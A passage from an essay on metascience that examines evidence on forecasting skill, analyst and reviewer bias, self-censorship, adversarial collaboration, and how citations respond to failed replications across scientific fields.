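Some teams entered both tournaments and could see how their first forecasts were turning out. Their revised forecasts were more accurate than their first, but no more accurate than those of teams that had just joined. They apparently learned little from their own mistakes beyond what anyone could see in the new data, though one round of feedback gave them little practice.

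### When experience produces skill

Weather forecasters do much better. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported that forecasters in the United States could give reliable probabilities. When reliable forecasters put the chance of rain at 30%, it rains about 30% of the time. Forecasters learn within a day or so whether it rained, and they can make hundreds of these forecasts a year. Someone who makes five-year political forecasts may see only a few sets of results in a career.

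In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when we should trust an experienced person's judgment. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment and Klein for studying skilled firefighters, so they expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions. The situation must contain valid cues, which are signs with a stable connection to what happens next. People must also have enough chance to learn those cues, through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units, for example, could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before blood tests showed it.

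Both conditions are necessary. Nobody can learn to predict a fair coin, however quickly they see each toss. Even for skilled people, only some of their work meets both conditions. Weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail, and financial professionals may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments but very little on long-term ones. Kahneman and Klein warn that feeling confident in a judgment is not a reliable sign that it is skilled.

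Kahneman and Klein thought that Tetlock's experts had failed because their subject lacked valid cues. They point out that the twentieth century would have been very different, in ways nobody could specify, if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. They concluded that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible". If so, better feedback would not help, and the experts' poor record shows only that their subject is hard. But the later results on nuclear weapons suggest that this conclusion is too broad.

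A forecast for tomorrow is both quicker to check and easier to make than one for years ahead, so comparing weather forecasts with political ones can't separate the effects of weak feedback from those of a harder subject. Small errors in the starting data ruin a detailed weather forecast within weeks, so a meteorologist would also do badly at predicting rain on a particular day five years from now. A better test would give forecasters the same questions but vary how often they learn the answers.

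### Fields that cannot choose their questions

In *Why Are The Human Sciences Hard?*, the philosophers Herrmann, Mohseni and Avakian propose two reasons why the human sciences might look harder than physics even if the questions in both were equally difficult. They assume that people judge a field by its most impressive successes.

They call one reason "rigid demands". A physicist who can't predict the path of each particle in a gas can instead study the gas's temperature, pressure and volume, which follow simple laws. But governments and central banks need forecasts of inflation and unemployment, so economists can't switch to easier questions.

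Suppose the difficulty of each question is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Nine such numbers divide that range into ten gaps of equal average length, so the easiest of nine questions has an average difficulty of 0.1. With 99 questions there are 100 gaps, so the easiest has an average difficulty of 0.01. A field whose members can try 99 questions will therefore usually have a much more impressive best result than a field with a fixed list of nine, although the average difficulty is 0.5 in both.

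This could explain why physics has more spectacular successes, such as the point predictions that Meehl admired. It explains differences in the reliability of ordinary published claims only if physicists also drop the hard questions and publish mainly on the easy ones. A commenter on the post objected that physicists did answer many of their original questions, about the motion of the planets, heat and the inside of the atom. The authors replied that people forget the questions physicists tried and abandoned.

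The other reason, "fruit in the hand", is that people can already predict everyday behaviour thanks to evolution and upbringing, so only the harder questions remain for science. If someone in a room of quietly working philosophers screams and smashes a glass against the wall, almost anyone can predict that the others will look up in alarm, and nobody calls this a scientific achievement. In the example with nine questions, if everyone can already answer the easiest one, the lowest difficulty among the remaining questions is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and their average difficulty is 0.55 instead of 0.5.

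Another commenter pointed out that people also understand physics intuitively, since they can roughly predict where a thrown rock will land. People may have evolved a better understanding of each other than of rocks, but the argument depends on how much better, which nobody has measured.

Herrmann and colleagues think there is about a 50% chance that the two hypotheses explain more than 1% of the variation between disciplines, and much less than a 1% chance that they explain more than half. They expect that the questions in some fields really are harder.

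### Wentworth's objection

In another comment on the post, the researcher John Wentworth suggested that social scientists are on average less able than physical scientists, and asked why able people would choose physics. Perhaps weak feedback lets poor work succeed in psychology, so able people go where success depends more on ability. Wentworth finds this explanation plausible but doubts it, because good feedback on a theory seems about as hard to get in physics as in psychology.

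Wentworth prefers an explanation based on what psychologists study. Much of psychology is about "social reality", roughly the world of status, norms and opinion, so people use psychological theories to compete within that world. The field also attracts people who naturally think in those terms. Wentworth believes both tendencies make for worse scientists.

The genetics of depression is evidence that Wentworth's account is incomplete. Findings became more reliable when samples grew, although the subject was still just as socially charged. The account also cannot easily explain why so many experiments on cancer cells fail to replicate. But Wentworth is right that good tests are hard to devise in any science. Physicists needed decades to settle some disputes, and string theorists still have no decisive test.

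A commenter replying to Wentworth blamed public demand instead. People badly want answers about psychology and nutrition, but researchers have no good way to find many of them, so a field can go wrong by supplying answers anyway. The commenter expected that replacing all psychology graduates with physicists and engineers would bring at best a brief improvement, because the newcomers would face the same incentives. This explanation is close to the thesis about weak feedback, with the addition that weak feedback does the most harm when many people want an answer.

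### People who react to predictions

Unlike comets, people respond to forecasts. If enough depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. The sociologist Robert Merton analysed such self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948.

Announcing a prediction can also make it false. Suppose a traffic service announces that x% of drivers will use a certain bridge. Drivers who hear a high figure choose another route, and the share who use the bridge turns out to be (80 − 0.6x)%. If the service announces 80%, 32% use the bridge, but an announcement of 50% is correct. The service can therefore make a correct prediction if it knows how drivers react and they keep reacting in the same way.

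*Reflexivity and fragility* compares cases in which studying something changes it with cases in which it doesn't. It concludes that prediction depends less on such changes than on whether causes have stable effects. On this view, the main risk to the traffic service's predictions is that drivers will react differently next month.

People's reactions to a prediction can also make feedback misleading. If a government believes a warning of famine and imports enough food to prevent it, the warning may look like a false alarm. Kahneman and Klein repeat Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease. His predictions would have had an excellent Brier score because he was making them come true.

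## Experiments on how preference shapes results

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that people accept geometry because it is "a thing that crosses no man's ambition, profit, or lust". He added that if a theorem about triangles had threatened the powerful, they would have burned every geometry book they could find.

Hobbes thought people agree about geometry because nobody cares which answer is true, but his career suggests that proofs matter too. From 1655 he published several supposed methods for constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, and defended them for more than twenty years against the Oxford mathematician John Wallis. He cared about the answer, but mathematicians could show where his constructions failed.

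A more plausible version of Hobbes's claim is that researchers' preferences shape their results where the evidence doesn't settle the question. Unreliable findings alone are not evidence for this, so testing it requires comparing what researchers want with what they find.

### Judging a field by its incentives

The pseudonymous writer Vladimir_M quotes Hobbes in *Some Heuristics for Evaluating the Soundness of the Academic Mainstream*, a 2011 essay on the discussion site LessWrong. The essay offers outsiders two rules of thumb for deciding how far to trust a field's experts.

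The first is to ask whether the field has plenty of interesting, doable research, which would let able people make a career from honest work. If it doesn't, they are unlikely to admit this and find other jobs, so they will keep producing work that only looks like science. Vladimir_M suspects that this has happened in parts of theoretical physics and computer science, and thinks most research on nutrition is worthless because so many causes affect people's health at once.

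The second test is whether ideology or money is at stake. Vladimir_M considers this the more serious problem, and gives the genetics of behaviour and modern history as examples of fields that have plenty of good questions but a lot of biased work. Macroeconomics fails both tests. Vladimir_M could not think of any ideologically charged field with reliably sound scholarship, but did find an exception to the first test. Historical linguists can work out which languages are related but often cannot date their common ancestors, and they reject unsound dating methods even though they have no better ones. If this is right, researchers with weak feedback can still keep to high standards.

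Climate science caused the most argument. Vladimir_M thought outsiders should not dismiss its critics, because the subject is so political, and found it suspicious that researchers rarely suggested any benefits from warming. A commenter called waveman, who already knew physics, had once shared these doubts and had checked several of the sceptics' arguments about the temperature record, natural causes of warming, how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation and how long it stays in the air. Waveman concluded that the climate scientists were right every time. Vladimir_M replied that the criticism mainly concerned far-fetched studies linking climate change to one thing after another.

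Another commenter explained why even unbiased researchers would expect climate change to do mostly harm. People have built cities and planted crops to suit the present climate, so most changes to it will make things worse. Official reports do project some benefits, such as slightly higher crop yields in cooler regions if warming is modest.

Commenters also pointed out that tobacco, asbestos and pesticide companies had a lot of money at stake, but academic researchers still reached the right conclusions about their products. Vladimir_M answered that money corrupts research mainly when the sponsor is so respected that nobody sees a conflict of interest. That may be true, but it makes the rule harder to test, because its defenders can explain away any counterexample by saying the sponsor wasn't respected enough.

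Both rules rest on one person's impressions of various fields. They may help an outsider see where researchers have a motive to distort results, but whether the distortion succeeds also depends on how easily others can catch it. For example, physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, whatever anyone thinks about climate policy.

### Many teams with the same data

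Researchers can directly study how their own choices affect results by giving many teams the same data and question. Any differences between the answers must come from the analysis.

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees they had met during their careers. Each team chose which other factors to allow for, such as a player's position or the strictness of different referees, and the teams used 21 different combinations.

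The teams' estimates of the odds ratio ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means that skin colour makes no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in this direction, nine found no significant relationship, and none found a significant effect in the opposite direction, so the teams disagreed less about the direction of the effect than about its size. The analysts' expertise, their beliefs about the answer and other analysts' ratings of each analysis did not readily explain the differences.

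In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test the influential claim that immigration reduces public support for government social policies, such as pensions and health care. The teams used surveys taken in 31 countries between 1985 and 2016. To remove any pressure to find something striking, the organizers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever their results.

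Seventy-one of the teams produced 1,253 estimates. Slightly more than half were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, as the claim predicts, and 17% were significantly positive. The teams drew 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the claim in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and said in 12 that the data could not test it.

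Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread using 107 recorded features of the teams and their models. The models' features explained 2.6% of the variation between estimates, and the researchers' characteristics at most 1.2%. About 95% of the variation remained unexplained, and they attributed this to the many small decisions that analysts make without noticing.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses instead of one. They could choose among measures of immigration and among six kinds of policy support. Immigration might reduce support for public housing without affecting support for pensions, so two teams with different answers could both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers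 have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than find the best possible test. Their answer is reasonable, but Engzell's point still matters because some of the disagreement came from a vague hypothesis and would shrink if researchers stated it more exactly.

Analysts also disagree when politics seems irrelevant. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a project in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. No two teams prepared the data the same way, and their choices affected their conclusions.

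### A random sample of published claims

These projects may exaggerate the problem, because their organizers could have picked questions that were unusually open to different analyses. The SCORE project avoided this by taking 100 published studies from a random sample of papers in the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Balazs Aczel and colleagues, describes 504 new analyses of the original data by 457 analysts, with at least five for each study.

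Analysts reached the same conclusion as the original paper in 74% of the new analyses, found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. Their estimated effect sizes agreed much less often, with 34% within 0.05 standard deviations of the original figure and 57% within 0.2.

Every analyst supported the original conclusion in 34% of the studies, and a majority did in 80%. If each analyst had an independent 74% chance of supporting it, all five would do so in only about 22% of studies (0.74⁵). The 34% figure is higher, which suggests that some claims hold up under almost any reasonable analysis, while others depend heavily on who does the work.

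Neither the analysts' self-rated statistical expertise nor the sample size made a clear difference. The type of study did seem to matter. The analysts unanimously supported the original conclusion for nearly half of the experiments, but for less than a third of the observational studies. This fits Spescha's view that experimenters need to make fewer doubtful assumptions.

The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 standard deviations compared with 0.43 for the originals. The original authors may have chosen analyses that gave larger effects, or the new analysts may have chosen ones that gave smaller effects, perhaps because they wanted to say something new. Even if the original authors did favor larger effects, they may only have wanted a publishable result. SCORE did not compare the results with what the researchers hoped was true.

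The analysts could read the original paper, which may have steered them towards its methods. SCORE also left out studies whose data it could not get or whose original results it had tried and failed to reproduce. Both choices could make published claims look more robust than they are.

### Researchers' views on immigration

Before the teams in the immigration experiment began their analysis, the organizers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, George Borjas and Nate Breznau (2026) used the answers to sort the 71 teams into three groups. Breznau led the original project, and Borjas is a Harvard economist who studies immigration.

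The table shows the average estimate for each group before any adjustment. A negative estimate means that support for social policies falls as immigration rises. The table also shows how highly other researchers in the experiment rated each group's methods, without knowing the team or its results. A rating near zero is average.

| Team's view of immigration | Teams | Average estimate | Average rating of methods |
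|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 31 | 0.014 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 0.35 |
| Against | 9 | −0.019 | 0.03 |

The groups' average estimates were close, but the groups differed more in how often they got significant results. Among the estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% were significantly negative and 3.7% were significantly positive. Among those from pro-immigration teams, 2.8% were significantly negative and 5.9% were significantly positive. After adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, size, skills and experience, Borjas and Breznau found a difference of 0.085 between the estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams (p = 0.008), which is about as large as the gap between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the estimates.

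Borjas and Breznau traced much of this difference to five choices: whether to combine the survey questions into one score, whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants or by yearly arrivals, whether to use a statistical model that allows for differences between countries and years, which countries to include, and whether to use the 2016 survey. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive ones. Borjas and Breznau estimate that these choices account for 68% of the difference between the two groups. This figure may be too high because they calculated the typical result of each combination from the teams that used it, so when only one team used a combination, the typical result was that team's own.

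### How one experiment gave two answers

Borjas and Breznau attribute the conflict with the 2022 paper to its adjustment for modelling choices. Suppose one measure of immigration gives an estimate of 0.05 and another gives −0.05, and that 80% of pro-immigration teams choose the first measure but only 20% of anti-immigration teams do. The average estimate is then 0.03 for the pro-immigration teams (0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.05) and −0.03 for the anti-immigration teams. But if we compare only teams that used the same measure, the difference disappears. Adjusting for the choice of measure hides the influence of ideology because ideology affected the estimates through that choice.

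The reasoning is sound but does not fully explain the conflict. Breznau and colleagues also compared the teams' views with their average estimates without adjusting for modelling choices, and found no significant association. The large difference in the later paper appears only after adjusting for the researchers' disciplines. Borjas and Breznau argue that this adjustment is necessary because sociologists, political scientists and economists learn different methods and may hold different political views.

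The two papers also address different questions. The first is mainly about how much of the whole spread researchers' characteristics could explain, and the second is about whether the groups differed on average. Groups can differ on average even when most of the variation is within them. In Borjas and Breznau's main analyses, ideology and all the adjustments together explained only about 7% of the variation. In City Journal, they called the average effect small and said the extremes stood out.

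Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers in Borjas and Breznau's study but rejected its conclusion. Borjas and Breznau had grouped teams by discipline and given each group its own baseline. When a group contains only one team, the baseline absorbs that team's average result, so it contributes nothing to the comparison between ideologies. Auspurg and Brüderl found that this grouping had in effect removed four teams, whose 80 estimates went against the ideology hypothesis. When they changed the grouping to include these teams, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they defined and weighted the estimates as the 2022 paper had done.

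In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Breznau and Borjas (2026) replied that nothing in Auspurg and Brüderl's comment required them to correct their conclusions. They added that the two critics had checked more than ten studies and found none of them robust, and that this suggested the critics might be biased. In another version of the reply, Borjas and Breznau called the claim of a coding error "simply false".

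Borjas and Breznau ran 883 models and found an effect of ideology in 88%, using a lenient significance threshold of 0.10. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models and found a significant positive effect in only three. These counts can't settle the dispute, because each side chose which models to include, and models that share a doubtful choice tend to agree with one another. As in the original experiment, reasonable analysts got opposite answers from the same data.

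A result that depends on how one codes the disciplines of four teams is weak evidence of ideological bias, whether or not the coding was a mistake. But the experiment is also weak evidence against bias, because only nine teams opposed immigration, and some researchers may have hidden their views because they knew the organizers would see their answers. The organizers had also removed the usual career rewards, and those rewards may be what turns a preference into a biased result.

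The question may also have been a poor test of ideology, because people who favour more immigration may want opposite results. A commenter on the blog post noted that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for the welfare state, while many left-wing academics hope it won't.

Even if the bias is real, researchers may not intend it. Borjas and Breznau suggest that analysts stop searching once they find an appealing result, much as Birge thought physicists had done when measuring the speed of light. Nobody can check this explanation, because the experiment did not record the analyses that teams tried and abandoned.

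### Reviewers who see the same methods

Experiments on reviewers give clearer evidence, because the experimenter can keep the methods the same and change only the results. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney reported sending versions of one manuscript to 75 referees for a behavioural psychology journal. The manuscript described a study of whether rewarding people for an activity makes them less interested in it, an idea behaviourists generally doubted. Every version described the same procedure, but the results supported the behaviourist view in some and contradicted it in others.

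In Mahoney's experiment, referees rated the methods more highly and were more willing to recommend publication when the results fitted the behaviourist view. The manuscript also contained an accidental mistake, which referees who received unwelcome results were much more likely to notice. Mahoney inferred the referees' views from the journal they reviewed for, so he could not compare referees who held different views.

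Borjas and Breznau describe two experiments with more political subjects. In the older one, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. In one version the activists had higher well-being than other students, and in the other they had lower. Left-leaning psychologists rated the version that favoured the activists significantly higher. More recently, Henning Finseraas and colleagues asked Norwegian researchers to evaluate an invented study of relations between a majority and a minority. The researchers rated the same design higher when the study's conclusion had left-liberal implications.

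A reviewer can have good reason to be suspicious of a surprising result. If a hundred sound studies have found that a drug works, a study that finds no effect may well contain a hidden fault. But this suspicion is less justified in a field with unreliable findings, because the reviewer's expectations come partly from papers that earlier reviewers accepted for matching their own expectations. It also does not justify rating a study's methods lower when the reviewer can see that they are the same as those of a study with the expected result.

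These experiments show that preferences can influence reviewers' judgments. They do not show how often an editor would have decided differently, because editors usually consult several referees. They also do not show that reviewers in sociology are more biased than those in physics, because nobody has run the same experiment in both fields.

### What psychologists say they keep quiet

Reviewers can affect only submitted work. To find out what researchers hold back, Cory Clark and colleagues surveyed 470 professors for *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024). They asked about ten controversial claims, for example that gender bias is not the main reason women are underrepresented in science and engineering.

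For every claim, some professors were completely certain it was true and others were completely certain it was false. Professors who were more confident that the claims were true reported more self-censorship. Almost all professors worried about social consequences if they said what they believed, and tenured professors reported as much fear as untenured ones. Most opposed punishing colleagues or suppressing research on moral grounds, so they may overestimate how many of their colleagues would object.

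Self-censorship could make a disputed claim look settled. Suppose 40 of 100 professors believe a claim and 60 reject it. If half of the believers and a tenth of the others stay silent, 20 people speak for the claim and 54 against it. Listeners will think that 27% of the group accepts it, when the true figure is 40%.

The survey cannot show that any of the ten claims is true, because a false belief can also be unpopular, and the people who keep it to themselves may have worse evidence. It also does not show how often fear changed a published result, because it recorded what professors said about themselves. Most of the professors Clark and colleagues invited did not take part, and those with strong feelings about censorship may have been more likely to answer. Testing whether weak feedback makes self-censorship worse would also require comparable surveys of mathematicians and physicists.

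American professors have much less to fear than Soviet geneticists did. They may lose friends, invitations or a promotion, a risk closer to the favouritism in Akerlof and Michaillat's model. The professors' disagreement also suggests that feedback on these ten claims is weak, because strong evidence would make it hard for experts to be completely certain of opposite answers.

### Working with an opponent

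Even in a blind analysis, researchers choose the question and the methods. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together, so each side can object to a biased choice before anyone knows the outcome. They agree beforehand on what each side predicts, usually ask a neutral colleague to settle disputes, and publish the results jointly. Kahneman promoted the method, and his paper with Klein on expert intuition came from one.

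In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth used a phone app to ask people at random moments how they felt, and found no such limit. Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator, and published *Income and Emotional Well-Being* in 2023.

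They suspected that both findings were partly right. Kahneman and Deaton had asked people whether they had felt certain emotions the day before, and most people gave answers near the top of the scale. The measure could therefore distinguish degrees of unhappiness much better than degrees of happiness. If extra money stops helping unhappy people beyond a certain income, the measure would show happiness levelling off even if happier people continued to benefit.

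The collaborators tested this on Killingsworth's data from 33,391 working adults. Among the least happy 15–20%, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly changed. For the rest it kept rising, and among the happiest people it rose faster above $100,000. Killingsworth had been right about most people, and Kahneman and Deaton had found a real pattern but described it too broadly. The data show only an association, so they do not prove that a pay rise would make a particular person happier.

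The method worked well here because both sides had good data and each accepted that the other might be right. It is harder to use when opponents distrust each other or can't agree on a test. It also can't correct an assumption that both sides share. But Borjas and Breznau could try it with Auspurg and Brüderl. The four could recruit new teams, including many more researchers who oppose immigration, and record every analysis the teams try. They would also have to agree on how to code the researchers' disciplines before seeing any results.

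## Whether published errors are corrected

Kahneman and Killingsworth corrected their own earlier findings in a joint paper. More often, one team publishes a claim, another reports failing to replicate it, and other researchers have to notice the second paper and decide whether to stop relying on the first. Citations record some of these decisions. But a citation may support a claim or criticize it, so some researchers also read the citing papers.

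### Citations after a failed replication

The 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology studies makes it easy to compare citations after failed and successful replications, because the original papers all came out in 2008 and the replications all came out together. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel 2022) examined citations to 98 of the original papers. A failed replication reduced citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, which was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister 2021), which used 95 of the same replications, also found little change.

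Many researchers may not have known about the failed replications. The project's report emphasized its overall result and did not cite the original papers, so readers could easily miss whether a particular study had replicated. The original authors had less excuse for not knowing, but *Revised* (2019), a blog analysis, found that authors whose studies had failed to replicate did not cite their own studies significantly less than authors whose studies had replicated.

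Some of the replications may themselves have been faulty. *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* describes several in which the original authors found problems in the new data. They posted their objections online, but the project did not change the status of those replications. If the objections are right, these replications also contain uncorrected errors.

*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) was a larger study and found a clearer effect. The researchers followed 228 papers before and after a failed replication. Citations to a paper usually rise for some years and then level off, so they modelled this pattern to estimate how many citations each paper would have received without the failure. On average, the papers received about 21 citations a year instead of the estimated 24, a drop of 14%, and the gap grew over time. This counts against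 the Good Science Project's conclusion that a finding stays influential even after it fails to replicate.

However, Clark and colleagues did not compare these papers with ones that had replicated or that nobody had tested. Psychologists were becoming warier of small studies in general during these years, which could explain part of the decline. Their estimate is also not far from von Hippel's, and a sample of 98 papers is too small to distinguish a modest drop from none. Together, the studies suggest that a failed replication reduces a paper's citations only slightly.

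### When the evidence against a finding is strong

Researchers can reasonably keep citing a paper after one ambiguous replication. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) therefore covers five psychology papers whose claims failed in very large replications, each run by many laboratories with a plan registered in advance.

| Original claim | People in original | People in replication | Original effect | Replication effect |
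|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using self-control leaves people with less of it (1998) | 67 | 2,141 | 2.05 | 0.04 |
| The same claim, tested with a computer task (2014) | 26 | 2,141 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Making people smile without noticing makes cartoons seem funnier (1988) | 92 | 2,124 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Seeing money increases support for free markets (2013) | 30 | 6,333 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Seeing the American flag moves people towards the Republicans (2011) | 70 | 4,896 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

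The effects are in standard deviations, except in the smiling study, where they are points on a rating scale. One replication tested both self-control papers.

The 1998 self-control paper received 191 citations in 2015, the year before its replication, and 199 in 2019. The share of citing papers that treated it favourably fell only from 79% to 77%. In 2019 only 18% of the papers that cited it also cited the replication. Psychologists responded more when the smiling study failed to replicate. Its citations fell from 56 to 41 a year, and the favourable share fell from 88% to 78%. The share of citing papers that mentioned the replication rose from 13% to 41%.

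More than 88% of the papers that cited the 2014 self-control study also cited the replication, which had used a version of that study's computer task. Specialists who knew the 2014 paper had probably heard of the replication, while many people who cited the famous 1998 paper had not. Defenders of the 1998 paper could also object that the replication had used a different task from that paper's.

Across the five cases, 60 papers cited the replication but still cited the original study favourably, and about half of them gave a reason. Hardwicke and colleagues found 58 arguments defending the original in all the papers that cited both studies, and 45 of these were based on differences in method or special conditions that the effect might need. These are auxiliary hypotheses of the kind Duhem described, and some may be true. More than half of the articles that defended an original study also collected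 new data.

Researchers often defended these findings without an obvious personal stake in the original paper. Hardwicke and colleagues identified an original author or a former collaborator in only 12 of the 45 articles, fewer than we would expect if people defended the findings mainly to protect their own reputations. The study may have missed some connections, and other defenders may have built their own research on the findings.

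The five papers were prominent, and the study followed them for only three to five years after the replications. Hardwicke and colleagues also point to similar evidence from medicine, where researchers kept citing observational findings favourably after randomized trials had contradicted them.

### Whether unreliable papers attract more citations

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citations of 80 papers from three replication projects, covering psychology, economics and social science experiments in *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that had failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that had replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not narrow after the replications came out, and only 12% of the papers that later cited a failed study acknowledged the failure.

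People who bet on the replications often predicted which papers would fail. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy therefore suggest that referees and editors knowingly accept weaker evidence for more interesting results. They could not test this because they had no data on rejected papers. A commenter on a blog post about the study offered a simpler explanation. Surprising results are more likely to be flukes and also attract more attention, so the same pattern could appear even if referees applied one standard to every paper.

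UC San Diego's announcement, *A New Replication Crisis*, stated that replicable papers were "cited 153 times less". Gelman (2024) pointed out in a blog post that 153 is the difference between the two groups' average citation counts, not the ratio. He also agreed with the researcher Carol Ting that it is a mistake to label a paper "nonreplicable" because one replication missed a significance threshold.

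More seriously, the result does not seem to hold more widely. The gap was largest among the 21 papers from *Nature* and *Science*, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that it was small and not significant in the psychology project alone. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) used 190 replication attempts, of which 80 had succeeded. Citation counts did not predict which ones succeeded, and the estimate leaned slightly the other way, with more cited papers replicating more often.

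Unreliable papers therefore may not attract more citations than reliable ones, but they do not seem to attract many fewer. Universities use citation counts when they hire and promote people. If citations are unrelated to whether a finding replicates, this form of social feedback does very little to correct false beliefs.

### Comparing whole fields

These studies cover psychology, economics and medicine, so they cannot show whether physicists correct their errors faster. In 2010, Daniele Fanelli, who studies bias in research, compared how often researchers in a wider range of fields report that their hypothesis was right. In a sample of 2,434 papers whose authors said they had tested a hypothesis, about 70% of those in space science reported support, compared with 92% in psychology and psychiatry. This made the odds of a positive result nearly five times as high in psychology and psychiatry.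 Fanelli thought that researchers in "softer" fields might have more freedom to find what they expect.

But a high share of positive results can also mean that researchers choose good hypotheses. If 96% of a field's hypotheses are true, every study has 95% power and journals publish everything, about 91% of its papers will report support. If only half of the hypotheses are true, studies have 60% power and 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out positive, only 32.5% of studies will find support. But if journals publish all the supportive studies and only one in 22 of the rest, about 91% of the published papers will again be positive.

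Nearly all of the first field's findings would replicate, but only about half of psychology's did in SCORE, so psychology cannot closely resemble that field. Publication bias or flexible analysis must therefore explain part of psychology's high share of positive results. Psychologists may also get more positive results because directional predictions are easy to satisfy, as Meehl argued. Fanelli's figures alone cannot separate these causes or show that space scientists are less biased.

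In 2013 Fanelli and Wolfgang Glänzel looked for signs of consensus in nearly 29,000 papers from 12 disciplines. They reasoned that researchers who agree on theory and methods should need less space to explain the background to their work and should cite more of the same sources. They measured features such as paper length, number of authors and overlap between reference lists. On most measures, biology fell between the physical and social sciences, which suggests a gradual change from one to the other.

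Some of these features also have other causes. A particle physics paper may have hundreds of authors because the equipment is huge, whether or not they agree about theory. And people can agree for reasons unrelated to evidence. Soviet biologists would have looked much more united after August 1948 than before, because the state had silenced the geneticists. Consensus is good evidence for a claim only if researchers would probably have disagreed if the claim were false.

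### After a leading scientist dies

Established scientists may also discourage new ideas, as they do in Akerlof and Michaillat's model. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied biomedical research after 452 leading US scientists died while still active, at a median age of 61.

Azoulay and colleagues first defined the small fields in which each deceased scientist had worked. For every paper the scientist had led in the last five years of life, a program found other papers on similar subjects by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts. The researchers compared the resulting 3,076 fields with 31,142 fields of similar leading scientists who had not died. Before the deaths, papers appeared at similar rates in both groups of fields, so a later difference was probably due to the deaths.

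After a scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field relative to the comparison fields, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Most of the extra papers came from people who had worked little or not at all in the field before. The number of outsiders' papers that later ranked in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not clearly change. The newcomers worked on the field's main questions but usually drew on more recent research and cited the dead scientist less.

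The leading scientists had probably not blocked outsiders directly. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that evaluate grants for the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, and another three had edited journals. Outsiders may have avoided competing with someone so eminent. Outsiders' output rose by about 13% after the death of a scientist with more citations than the group's median, compared with about 4% after the death of one of the others.

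Former collaborators may also have kept outsiders away. In the fields of the more eminent scientists, outsiders published about 14% more where few of the collaborators had served on grant panels, but showed no clear increase where more had. Azoulay and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because the two groups of fields may have differed in other ways.

The study is good evidence that a leading scientist's presence can keep other people out of a field, but much weaker evidence that leading scientists protect errors, because the newcomers' papers did not necessarily contradict earlier work. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that leading scientists hold on to their position "a bit too long". That judgment depends partly on how highly cited the newcomers' papers were, and citations don't reliably show whether a finding is correct. Azoulay and colleagues also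 warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small, or particle physics, where they are enormous.

### Theories that fade away

In 1978 Meehl described how theories usually end in what he called soft psychology, which includes the study of personality and social behaviour. People are enthusiastic at first, then inconsistent results accumulate and supporters make excuses. Eventually everyone loses interest and works on something else, without anyone having refuted the theory. He thought that in more developed sciences a theory usually either becomes part of accepted knowledge or gets refuted.

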